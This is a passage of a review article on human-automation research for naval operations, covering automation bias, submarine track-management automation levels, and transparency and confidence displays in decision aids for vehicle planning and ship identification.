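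The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to education. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become a common tool for students. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft shapes does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker for people of university age, who took up the new tools early. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one. The director of a course the cadets were taking asked them to take part, so they may have tried harder than people filling in an online survey. West Point also selects its students, who might have done as well before their first lesson there.

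Comparing first-year and final-year cadets would come closer to isolating the effect of education, particularly if everyone practised on the aircraft until they reached the same score. Wrong advice did mislead these cadets less than it misled the civilians, but that is not good evidence that the curriculum was responsible. Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts about training therefore still stand, except for training in which trainees see the aid fail.

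The experiment has two larger gaps for a navy. First, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not detect omission errors, in which someone fails to act because an aid gave no alert. Omissions were the more common error among the officers the TADMUS researchers observed, and the crew of the *Stark* was also too slow to act. Second, the participants were students who will become Army second lieutenants, and they judged still pictures one at a time, alone. A tactical action officer handles many moving tracks, with reports from a team that may already have accepted the aid's label.

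Experience with the aid may matter as much as rank or service. The cadets made only ten decisions and had no time to get used to an aid that was nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3 per cent may well be too low an estimate for an officer who has watched an aid identify airliners correctly every day for six months.

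## Submarine track management: how much of the task to automate

Unlike the West Point cadets, a submarine's track manager watches many moving contacts at once. At the University of Western Australia, Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore, Stephanie Chen and colleagues have tested students on a simplified version of this job to find out how much of it to automate.

### Three tasks on one display

The display shows the participant's submarine and the contacts around it, whose positions and headings keep changing. The participant has to classify each contact based on its position and movement, mark when it reaches its closest point of approach, and order the submarine to dive when the contacts' movements make that necessary.

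Marking the closest approach is harder than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship is 10 nautical miles due north of the submarine and that, relative to the submarine, it moves 9 miles south and 3 miles east every hour. If r is the ship's relative position and v its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

which here is 90/90, or one hour. The ship is then 1 mile north and 3 miles east of the submarine, 3.2 miles away. In the 12 minutes before that, its range shrinks by only about half a mile. Software can calculate the moment in advance, but a person without it has to keep coming back to the contact until the range stops falling, and has to classify other contacts in the meantime.

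All three tasks depend on the same facts about position and heading, so automating one may affect how well the operator does the others.

### Automation that leaves the decisions to the operator

*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with automation that helped to gather and analyse information but made no decisions. The experimenters varied the task load and compared each of three arrangements with having no automation: automation that was always on, automation that participants switched on and off as they liked, and automation that switched itself on and off according to the task load.

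Automation that was always on improved performance on the tasks it supported and lowered participants' workload ratings, but it reduced their situation awareness. A likely reason is that participants looked at the contacts less because the software had already extracted the information they needed. Automation under the participants' control gave moderate gains with the same loss of awareness. Automation that adjusted to the task load improved neither performance nor workload and still reduced awareness.

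Under all three arrangements, participants also did worse on the task that needed the same kind of information but had no automation. An evaluation that scored only the tasks with automation would have missed this loss. The 1996 test of the TADMUS prototype could have missed a similar loss, since most of its measures covered things the display was built to help with.

The experimenters also had participants return to manual work after using automation, and found no significant loss of performance under any arrangement. They could have missed a small loss.

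### Automation that recommends or acts

In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), Tatasciore and four colleagues then compared automation that gathers and analyses information with automation that recommends a decision. Students who received recommendations performed better and reported less workload than those who had the simpler automation or none. The simpler automation improved performance only moderately and reduced situation awareness. Both groups with automation did worse than the manual group on the task that was not automated, by about the same amount. The experiment therefore detected no added drawback to recommending decisions rather than only analysing information.

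Late in the session, the automation either stopped unexpectedly or gave wrong advice. Participants coped when they knew it was off, and those who received recommendations also coped when the advice was wrong. Their ability to cope with a known shutdown is only partly reassuring, because a faulty classifier at sea gives no warning that it has failed.

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), by Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, compared three groups. One had no automation, another received recommended actions, and for the third the software carried out the actions itself. The automation was reliable until late in the task, when it recommended or carried out a wrong classification.

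The recommendations again improved performance on the automated tasks and lowered workload, but they harmed performance on the task left to the students. When the software acted by itself, performance on the automated tasks was perfect by default until the failure, since the students were not doing them. These students also had a lower workload, and unlike those who received recommendations, they did no worse than the manual group on the remaining task. Handing a task over completely may free more attention than sharing it, because checking a recommendation takes attention.

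When the software misclassified a contact, the students whose software acted for them were less likely to notice the error than those who had received a recommendation. Immediately afterwards they also classified contacts less accurately than the manual group, although overall they returned to manual work as well as that group did. Having to act on a recommendation gives a person an occasion to look at the contact. Automatic classification removes that occasion, as do the preset rules that assign identities to tracks on an Aegis ship.

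The table compares each arrangement with having no automation, except where it says otherwise.

| Experiments | What the automation did | Automated tasks | Workload | Situation awareness | Task left to the person | When the automation stopped or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 2017 | Gathered and analysed information, always on | Better | Lower | Worse | Worse | No significant loss |
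| Chen, 2017 | The same, switched by the participant | Moderately better | Lower | Worse | Worse | No significant loss |
| Chen, 2017 | The same, switched by task load | No gain | No gain | Worse | Worse | No significant loss |
| Tatasciore, 2020 | Gathered and analysed information | Moderately better | Higher than with recommendations | Worse | Worse | Participants coped when they knew it was off |
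| Tatasciore, 2020 | Recommended decisions | Better still | Lower | No worse than with analysis alone | Worse | Participants coped, also with wrong advice |
| Tatasciore, 2022 | Recommended actions | Better | Lower | No cost reported | Worse | Participants detected the failure more often than when the software acted |
| Tatasciore, 2022 | Carried out actions | Perfect until the failure | Lower | No cost | No cost | Participants missed the failure more often |

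### The lumberjack effect

These experiments test a pattern called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that the evidence for it comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

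For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by how much they automated and by how well people did, then correlated the two rankings. A value of +1 means that results improved with every step up in automation, and −1 that they got worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand (nine experiments), and −0.29 for situation awareness (11 experiments). Workload tended to fall as automation increased (−0.24), though it rose in two of 12 experiments. These correlations measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far, so they can't be used to estimate how many seconds or errors each step adds.

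In the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The analysts concluded that this was the critical boundary, beyond which people become much more vulnerable to failures.

That conclusion depends on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments seem to have supplied a figure for manual performance after a breakdown (−0.82 and −1.00). Both experiments came from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, and one is the life-support study in which students accepted a wrong diagnosis.

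The submarine results agree with the meta-analysis that routine work generally improved and workload fell as the software did more. They differ on how much automation it took for harms to appear. The submarine operators' awareness and manual performance already suffered when the software only gathered and analysed information, and recommendations added no further loss. When the software began to act, the next clear harm was that operators failed to notice a mistake, not that they were unable to do the work by hand.

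Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers categorize their measures. The meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor situation awareness. By that definition, the students who overlooked the wrong classification in the 2022 experiment had lost awareness, although the experiment's separate measure of awareness showed no decline.

### Slower recovery in air traffic control

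The same laboratory did find slower recovery in another task. Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students who directed simulated air traffic in three half-hour scenarios. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off, and kept them from coming within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. The automation dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed six.

For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software itself changed one aircraft's height. In both groups, the student had to find the six conflicts the software missed without help.

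The two groups caught about the same share of the conflicts that the automation missed, but the students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones they caught. An aircraft at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the minimum separation. Those students also reported considerably more trust in their automation, although both versions missed the same conflicts. The students with highlighting raised more false alarms.

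The experiment compared two kinds of automation but had no manual group, so it cannot show whether either was better than no automation. The aid also missed one conflict in five, which gave the students more reason to stay alert than a nearly perfect system would.

### Automation that switches on under load

If automation helps with heavy workload but reduces awareness, a natural compromise is to use it only when the operator needs it. Researchers call this adaptive automation when the system does the switching and adaptable automation when the operator does. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* traces the idea to W. B. Rouse's 1988 work on adaptive aiding and describes it as supporting people only when their performance is at risk. According to UWA's *Human-Machine Performance in Submarine Track Management*, the Australian defence department's science agency gave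 Loft and Troy Visser A$79,974 for a one-year project, starting in July 2015, on adapting automation to protect submarine operators against fatigue.

Chen found that automation that adjusted to the task load lowered awareness and brought no benefit. Workload can stay raised for a while after a task passes between person and machine, and a system that switches at the busiest moment makes the operator adjust just when there is most to do. Participants who did the switching themselves could choose a better moment, which may be why they saw some benefit.

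Adaptive automation has done better in other experiments. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust was healthier when an event or the operator's own state triggered the change in automation, and when the system made the change visible and let the operator override it quickly. Johnson's average covers many tasks, and Chen's experiments show that the gain is not guaranteed in submarine track management.

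Much depends on what triggers a change in the level of automation. Griffiths and colleagues asked their students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10, hoping to find ratings that predicted who would miss the next failure. When students rated their workload one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation missed. When they rated their fatigue one point above average, they were 1.40 times less likely to do so. Students who rated their trust one point higher than usual were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the conflict, perhaps because trust rose as they learned to predict what the automation would get wrong.

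These links may not be stable. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths, in which 102 students used the more automated version, workload predicted nothing and higher trust was associated with slower recovery. Neither that effect of trust nor the earlier effect of fatigue appeared again in 2025. A ship would need a better-established rule to adjust its automation based on such ratings, and an officer in combat has no time to fill in a questionnaire every three minutes.

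The workload result also suggests a problem with systems that hand more work to the machine when the operator is overloaded, because that is when the operator is least likely to notice what the machine misses. The handover may reduce the load enough to solve this problem, but the 2025 experiment could not test that because it kept the degree of automation fixed for each student. Designers face a similar choice about who controls the display of an aid's reasons. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied that choice with uninhabited vehicles in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*.

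### From students to submariners

The best evidence on whether these results carry over to real crews comes from the pair of experiments in which uncertain contact positions impaired students but not expert submariners. In *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance*, both groups answered questions under the situation present assessment method, which keeps the simulation and its displays running. The operator accepts each question when ready and then answers it. Researchers usually treat a long wait before accepting as a sign of heavy workload, and a quick, correct answer as a sign of good awareness.

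The students took 2.18 seconds on average to accept a question, and the experts took 20 seconds. The experts who took longer to accept compiled more accurate tactical pictures, so they were probably finishing something more important first rather than being overloaded, which is the usual interpretation of a slow acceptance. How the experts then answered was unrelated to the accuracy of their pictures. For the students, awareness scores did help to predict performance, so a measure that works on undergraduates may measure something else, or nothing, in a submarine.

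Automation that reduces students' awareness scores might leave experts' performance intact, or the awareness questions might not detect a real loss. The experiment with experts cannot show which is true, because it varied how uncertain the contacts' positions were and did not vary automation. An experienced track manager may know what to check when an aid classifies a contact, but Mosier's study of airline pilots shows that experience does not guarantee that someone will check.

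Submariners also work in teams, while Chen's and Tatasciore's participants worked alone. *Go Deeper, Go Deeper* studied teams in simulated operations to follow a priority contact covertly. It found that the number of contacts changed how the team worked, such as how often it could use the periscope, and that this shifted the burden between operators and created possible bottlenecks. Automating one operator's job could also shift the burden, and an experiment on a single operator would not detect that.

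Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2019), in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*, simulated a control room where operators combine data from several sensors to locate contacts. Teams had better awareness and compiled a better tactical picture when the consoles shared more of their information. Chen's automation also brought information together but reduced awareness. The results may differ because automated analysis gives operators less reason to examine the information themselves, whereas sharing makes more of it available to them.

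Crews may also choose not to use automation. On some modern submarines, a partly automated optronic system, which uses cameras and other sensors on a mast, has replaced the periscope. Operators have been reluctant to use its automated functions because they know the old periscope's manual procedures. Most of the students in these experiments had no such habits and no choice about the automation. The gains and losses found in the experiments do not apply to a crew that leaves the automation off.

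## Uninhabited vehicle planning: showing the reasons behind a recommendation

The submarine experiments varied how much of the work the software did. Loft, Tatasciore and their colleagues have also run experiments in which the software always did the same job and only the amount of reasoning it displayed changed. In these, a program recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with nobody aboard), and a student accepts or rejects the recommendation. The task is much simpler than commanding a warship in combat, but each mission ends in a yes or no to the recommendation, so experimenters can count hits and correct rejections directly.

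### Goals, reasons and outcomes

Most of the displays follow a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), which Jessie Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Its three levels match the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the operator the software's goal and its proposal. Level 2 adds the reasons for the proposal. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome of following it and how uncertain that prediction is.

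The model specifies what information a display should contain, and the designer decides how to present it. One "level 3" display may therefore be a paragraph of text and another a bar chart.

### One mission at each level

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a typical version of the task. The following mission uses the paper's rules with invented figures.

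A student must choose either an aerial or a surface vehicle to search an area off a coast. The choice depends on three capabilities: the time to reach the area, how easily others can discover the vehicle, and fuel consumption. Lower scores are better on all three. Each capability has a weight, and the right vehicle is the one that scores better on the capabilities with the greater combined weight.

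| Capability | Weight | Aerial vehicle | Surface vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20, plus 14 for a storm | 28 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 36, minus 6 for fog |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 35 | 45 |

The storm and the fog appear as yellow symbols on a map. Two more symbols lie off both routes, and the student should ignore them. With the storm and fog included, the surface vehicle does better on time (28 against 34) and discoverability (30 against 40), which together carry 90 per cent of the weight.

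The program, called the Recommender, has not accounted for the storm. It gives the aerial vehicle a time of 20, counts time and fuel (55 per cent of the weight) in its favour and recommends it as Plan A, although the right answer is Plan B.

| Transparency | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Aerial vehicle as Plan A; a table with taller rows for time and discoverability, because they carry more weight |
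| Levels 1 and 2 | Also labels marking the aerial vehicle "better" on time and fuel and "poorer" on discoverability, and bars with the Recommender's final scores |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Also a fog symbol and "−6" above the surface vehicle's discoverability bar, and no symbol above the aerial vehicle's time bar |

At level 1, the student can find the mistake only by solving the whole problem alone. With all three levels, the student can find it by comparing the symbols on the map with those above the bars, because the storm is on the map but missing from the chart. If the Recommender had counted the storm but added only 4, the storm's symbol would appear on the chart with the wrong number beside it.

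A mistake in the chart does not always make the advice wrong. If the storm had set the aerial vehicle back by only 5, the vehicle would still have come out ahead on time, and overlooking the storm would not have changed the advice. The experimenters put harmless errors like this into a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that students could not succeed by rejecting Plan A whenever they spotted an error.

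Levels 2 and 3 are hard to separate here. The effect of a storm on arrival time is both a reason for the recommendation and a forecast, so the experiments provide little evidence about which level accounts for the results.

### Mixed results, 2016 to 2023

The early experiments were encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants acted as the operator of a mixed group of vehicles. Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020. In both, people used the advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, without taking longer or reporting more workload. A 2022 systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes one study in which transparency helped people accept more of the correct proposals and reject more of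 the wrong ones.

Bhaskara and colleagues got the opposite result in 2021. With more transparency, their participants were more inclined to accept the program's advice, rejected fewer of its wrong recommendations and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Bhaskara's review for the Australian defence department's science agency also notes that the most transparent display did not always give the best result.

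Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, tested whether people check an automated aid's advice more carefully on missions where mistakes carry a larger financial penalty. Participants could check the aid's sums with a calculator, paying for each use. On high-risk missions they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, and their workload rose. Greater transparency reduced checking and removed the extra time people otherwise spent on high-risk missions, but it did not make decisions more accurate.

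Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if the display showed participants what they would otherwise have had to look up, but less reassuring if they took the presence of reasons as a sign that someone had already checked. Accuracy did not rise, so the only benefits of transparency in this experiment were speed and saved effort.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 participants, mostly students, 120 missions each, with a limit of 60 seconds per mission. The aid was right on 65 per cent of missions for some participants and on 90 per cent for others. The display covered either levels 1 and 2 or all three levels. Participants scored a hit only if they got the plan right and correctly judged whether the Recommender's figures were accurate.

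With the fuller display, the average hit rate was 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the plainer display, and correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18. The gain was largest with the less reliable aid. Only people with the plainer display rejected much of that aid's good advice, so transparency reduced disuse.

The fuller display did not significantly reduce misuse, measured by how often people correctly rejected wrong advice. Among people with that display, the correct rejection rate was 0.76 with the 65 per cent aid and 0.65 with the 90 per cent aid. This drop is uncertain because the overall test for an interaction was not significant, and the 90 per cent aid gave wrong advice on at most 12 of the 120 missions. It should still concern navies, because an aid good enough to buy would be closer to the 90 per cent one.

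### The 2024 experiment with confidence labels

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft then asked whether an aid should also display how certain its recommendation is. Their 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, 100 with the level 1 display (low transparency) and 100 with all three levels (high transparency), in an order that varied between participants. They had 25 seconds for each mission, and running out of time counted as a mistake. After each mission they learned whether the Recommender's choice and their own were correct. The two-hour session began with a 20-minute presentation and 20 practice missions without the aid.

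The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions, and the students knew that it was "only reasonably reliable". Sixty-seven of them saw a label beside each recommendation that read either "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and the other 64 saw no label. The experimenters explained that "highly" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat" 60 per cent. These rates held exactly in each block of 100 missions, where 45 of the 50 "highly" confident recommendations were right and 30 of the 50 "somewhat" confident ones were.

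| | Low transparency | High transparency | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

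The first two columns cover all 131 students, and the last two cover only those who saw labels. One of the paper's tables appears to print the two hit rates for transparency in the wrong order, but the paper's text and other tables match the figures here.

### Better judgement and readier agreement

High transparency improved the students' ability to tell good advice from bad: their hit rate rose while their correct rejection rate held steady.

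But the students also became more willing to accept recommendations, which cancelled most of the improvement in how often they rejected wrong ones. In 100 missions, a typical student with low transparency rejected about 10 correct recommendations and accepted 7 wrong ones. With high transparency, the same student rejected about 7 correct ones and still accepted about 7 wrong ones. The signal detection formulas imply that if the cut-off for accepting advice had not changed, the students' better judgement would have raised the correct rejection rate by about five percentage points instead of one.

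If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the shift was an improvement. The best response bias with this aid is then about −0.6 for someone with the students' sensitivity under low transparency and about −0.5 under high. The students were at −0.25 and −0.39, so they were too suspicious in both conditions, but less so with the fuller display. A navy would probably accept the shift when choosing which drone to send, but might not when deciding whether an aircraft is hostile.

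It is odd that the students caught no more errors, because the Recommender went wrong only by missing a factor or getting its size wrong, and the chart showed both kinds of mistake. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people don't always process such information well enough to verify advice, but they did not track what participants looked at. Some may have skipped the chart when the recommendation seemed plausible. Others may have looked at it without noticing the missing symbol, like the engineering students in Manzey's life-support experiment.

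The recommendation on its own may have helped the students very little. In practice missions without the aid, they chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. With the aid, the weighted average of their hit and correct rejection rates was about 82 per cent at low transparency and 87 per cent at high transparency. The comparison is rough, because they were beginners during practice and had done many more missions by the end.

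### Why the labels brought no net gain

The students used the labels. When a label showed high confidence, they accepted the Recommender's advice more readily and faster, and reported less workload. They accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice, so their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, did not change significantly. Across all missions, the group with labels did no better than the group without them on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. High transparency did not change the effect of the labels. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had expected low-confidence labels to prompt people to check the chart at the right moments, but found no evidence of this.

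They attribute this to the two kinds of mission cancelling out, since each label appeared equally often. A calculation suggests a further reason, that accurate labels could help only slightly in this task. The signal detection model predicts that a person with a sensitivity of 2, who considers both mistakes equally serious and always sets the best cut-off, would be right on 87.3 per cent of missions without labels and 88.8 per cent with them. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

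By the same calculation, the ideal user would accept more than half of the wrong recommendations labelled highly confident, because checking hard enough to catch them would mean rejecting too much good advice. Students who saw the labels accepted 36 per cent of these wrong recommendations. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence label therefore encourages an officer to accept high-confidence errors, so it suits decisions in which such errors are tolerable.

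The labels also matched the recommendations' actual reliability by design, because experimenters assigned them at random, in fixed proportions, to recommendations they already knew to be right or wrong. A program at sea has to estimate its own reliability, and the estimate may be poor for a kind of aircraft it has rarely encountered. Random assignment also removed any link between a low-confidence label and a visible cause such as a difficult mission. A real aid's confidence might be low because a sensor had dropped out, and telling the operator this would give them something to check.

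Other experiments on confidence information have had different results. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and those who saw its changing confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Because there were only two options, doing the opposite of low-confidence advice was usually right, and some pilots did this every time. This would not have helped the Western Australian students, because even the less confident advice they received was right more often than not.

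Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, and found that showing them an aid's confidence did not help, whether as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. But Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with several degrees of urgency worked better than on-off alarms. Their participants also had a second task, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that people depend more on such cues when they have less time to verify the advice. A watch officer always has a second task, so this is the most hopeful argument for confidence labels at sea, but the 2024 experiment did not test it.

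### Explanations without advice, and explanations on request

If people lean towards advice that comes with reasons, one remedy might be to show the reasons without the advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, and the others saw the Recommender's calculations at one of two levels of detail.

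Recommendations raised accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent and saved about a second per decision. The extra information helped significantly only when a recommendation came with it, but the evidence for that pattern is weak, because a direct test found no difference between its effect with and without a recommendation. Students without a recommendation looked at the calculations a little more critically. They judged correctly whether the figures were accurate on 94 per cent of missions, against 93 per cent for students with one, a difference that is statistically significant but tiny in practice. The experiment does not support removing the recommendation.

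In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues tried a different remedy. They let people choose the fuller display mission by mission, on the theory that someone who asks for reasons will read them. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time over 150 missions. In the first experiment, 73 students asked for the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions, and in the second, 88 students did so on 43 per cent. They asked mostly when a mission looked hard, not when it carried a higher penalty. About a sixth of the first group and nearly a quarter of the second never asked.

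Letting students choose a display did not make them more accurate than fixing either one. In the first experiment, high transparency also lacked its usual advantage over low transparency, perhaps because the two kinds of mission alternated at random, so students had no chance to develop a way of reading the chart. In the second experiment, the advantage in sensitivity appeared only when the displays came last in the session. An officer who sees an explanation panel for the first time during a crisis would probably gain little from it. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention unpublished data in which people better at controlling their attention benefited more.

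They then pooled the differences between low and high transparency from six of the group's experiments, including these two. The table gives the pooled result and the separate findings from 2021 onwards.

| Experiment | Telling good advice from bad | Leaning towards agreement | Rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, 2021 | Worse | Stronger | Less often |
| Loft and colleagues, 2023 | No more accurate decisions | Less checking | No gain reported |
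| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | More hits | No separate measure | No change |
| Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023 | Better | Stronger | Little or no gain |
| Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, 2024 | Better | Stronger | Little or no gain |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024 | Better | Stronger | No change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | No change | Stronger | No change |
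| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | No significant gain overall | No significant change | No change |
| Six experiments pooled | Better | Stronger | No change |

The pooled analysis also found faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust. All six experiments came from one laboratory and used much the same task, so the pooled figures describe that task well but may be less accurate for other tasks.

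*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a message that told participants with inappropriate trust to take their time and check the display carefully. The message had no effect on accuracy, while transparency again improved accuracy and speed.

An Army experiment suggests that explanations can also backfire when they leave the operator with more questions. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles while a program suggested route changes. When participants knew only about their current route, seeing the program's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. Adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again and lowered their performance. In a second experiment, where participants could see the facts about both routes, the reasons made little difference.

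### Shorter deadlines and experienced operators

Tatasciore and Loft gave students either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and raised workload. High transparency still helped, but it did not make up for the lost time. The harm from the shorter limit is unsurprising, because students in the confidence experiment took 11 or 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision when they had up to 25. Calfee and Rowe's experts allowed an aggressive air-defence officer a similar time, ten seconds. In the 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, adding a second task had a similar effect to shortening the time limit, and transparency did not cancel the harm.

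Research on transparency in general is more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium benefit for speed, and better situation awareness. It also found that people depended more on automation when it was more transparent, which is consistent with the stronger tendency to agree with recommendations in the vehicle task.

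Several studies have tested experienced people in realistic simulators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three studies of licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship's navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft write that such studies have generally found better performance with transparency, but they advise care in urgent work such as navigation.

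Many of these operators supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, whereas the students accepted or rejected one proposal after another. The operators' results make it likely that a good display of reasons helps professionals understand a system, and perhaps respond faster. The results are weaker evidence that professionals would catch more of an aid's rare wrong recommendations, and the student experiments also give little reason to expect this.

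In addition, the map in the student experiments was always right. It showed the storm, and the Recommender's mistake was in how it used that information. At sea, a sensor may miss the storm too, and the operator would then see a chart and a map that agree.

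## Hostile ships and collision courses: highlights, reasons and confidence figures

In the vehicle-planning task, everything a student needed stayed on the screen until the decision, but much of a watch officer's evidence is movement, which is gone as soon as it has happened. Christopher Wickens, Benjamin Clegg, Colleen Patton, Rebecca Pharmer, C. A. P. Smith and colleagues, most of them at Colorado State University, have built two tasks in which an aid gives advice about moving ships. One is to find a hostile ship among several, and the other is to avoid a collision.

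### Which of six ships is hostile

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested 126 adults in the United States who were recruited online and had no naval experience. Each participant steered one ship on a map with six others, one of them hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in or shadowed it by copying its every move from a distance. Three of the others were heading for their own destinations, and two were patrolling in a rectangle.

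All the ships moved each time the participant did, so the participant could test them, much as a warship may alter course to see whether a contact follows. One move was weak evidence, because every ship went in a random direction about a quarter of the time. After between 5 and 35 moves, the participant named the hostile ship and its behaviour.

From the sixth move, an aid counted how many of each ship's moves matched hunting or shadowing and highlighted the most likely suspect in yellow. Half the participants also saw the reason below the map, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. Everyone did 8 trials alone, 16 with the aid and then 2 more alone.

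In the group's earlier studies, people without an aid were right about half the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. With the aid, participants were right on 75 per cent of trials, which Patton and colleagues describe as a gain of about 25 per cent, and they needed about 16 moves instead of 20. But the aid alone picked the right ship on 87 per cent of trials, so it did better than the people using it.

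The scoring accounts for half of that gap, because participants had to name the behaviour as well as the ship. They named the behaviour correctly in 93 per cent of the cases where they had the right ship, so someone who always named the yellow ship and was equally good at naming behaviour would have scored about 81 per cent.

Most of the rest is good advice that participants ignored. They agreed with the aid on 87 per cent of all trials and on 71 per cent of those where it was wrong, which implies they accepted about 89 per cent of its correct recommendations. Participants were much better at the task with the aid, but they were poor at telling when it was wrong. By the signal detection formulas, their sensitivity was roughly 0.7, compared with about 2 for the students who judged vehicle recommendations.

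Participants also stopped too early to get the aid's most accurate advice. In simulations, its accuracy rose with every move and levelled off at 94 per cent after about 24 moves. Accuracy also depended on how the participant steered, because someone who happened to sail parallel to a patrolling ship made that ship look like a shadower.

| With the aid | Highlight only | Highlight and reason | Significant difference? |
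|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 | Yes |
| Moves before deciding | 15.1 | 16.5 | No |
| Agreed with the aid, all trials | 86% | 88% | No |
| Agreed with the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% | No |
| Named the behaviour correctly, given the right ship | 92.9% | 93.5% | No |
| Accuracy on the two trials after the aid was gone | 39% | 50% | No |

The reason made people trust the aid slightly more, but the experiment detected no other effect, including on accuracy with the aid. A questionnaire alone would therefore have made the explanation seem effective.

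### Advice to turn left against the rules

In the collision task, another ship approaches from the right. International rules require the participant's ship to give way and pass behind the other, which usually means turning right. Sometimes turning left and passing ahead would leave more room. An aid named Caskade recommends which way to turn.

*Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with the decision aid Caskade. In one, the aid's advice was based only on how far apart the ships would pass. In the other, it was also based on the rules and on how closely the ship kept to its course. Participants relied heavily on the aid in both experiments, but they were more willing to follow advice that agreed with the rules, even when doing so reduced safety.

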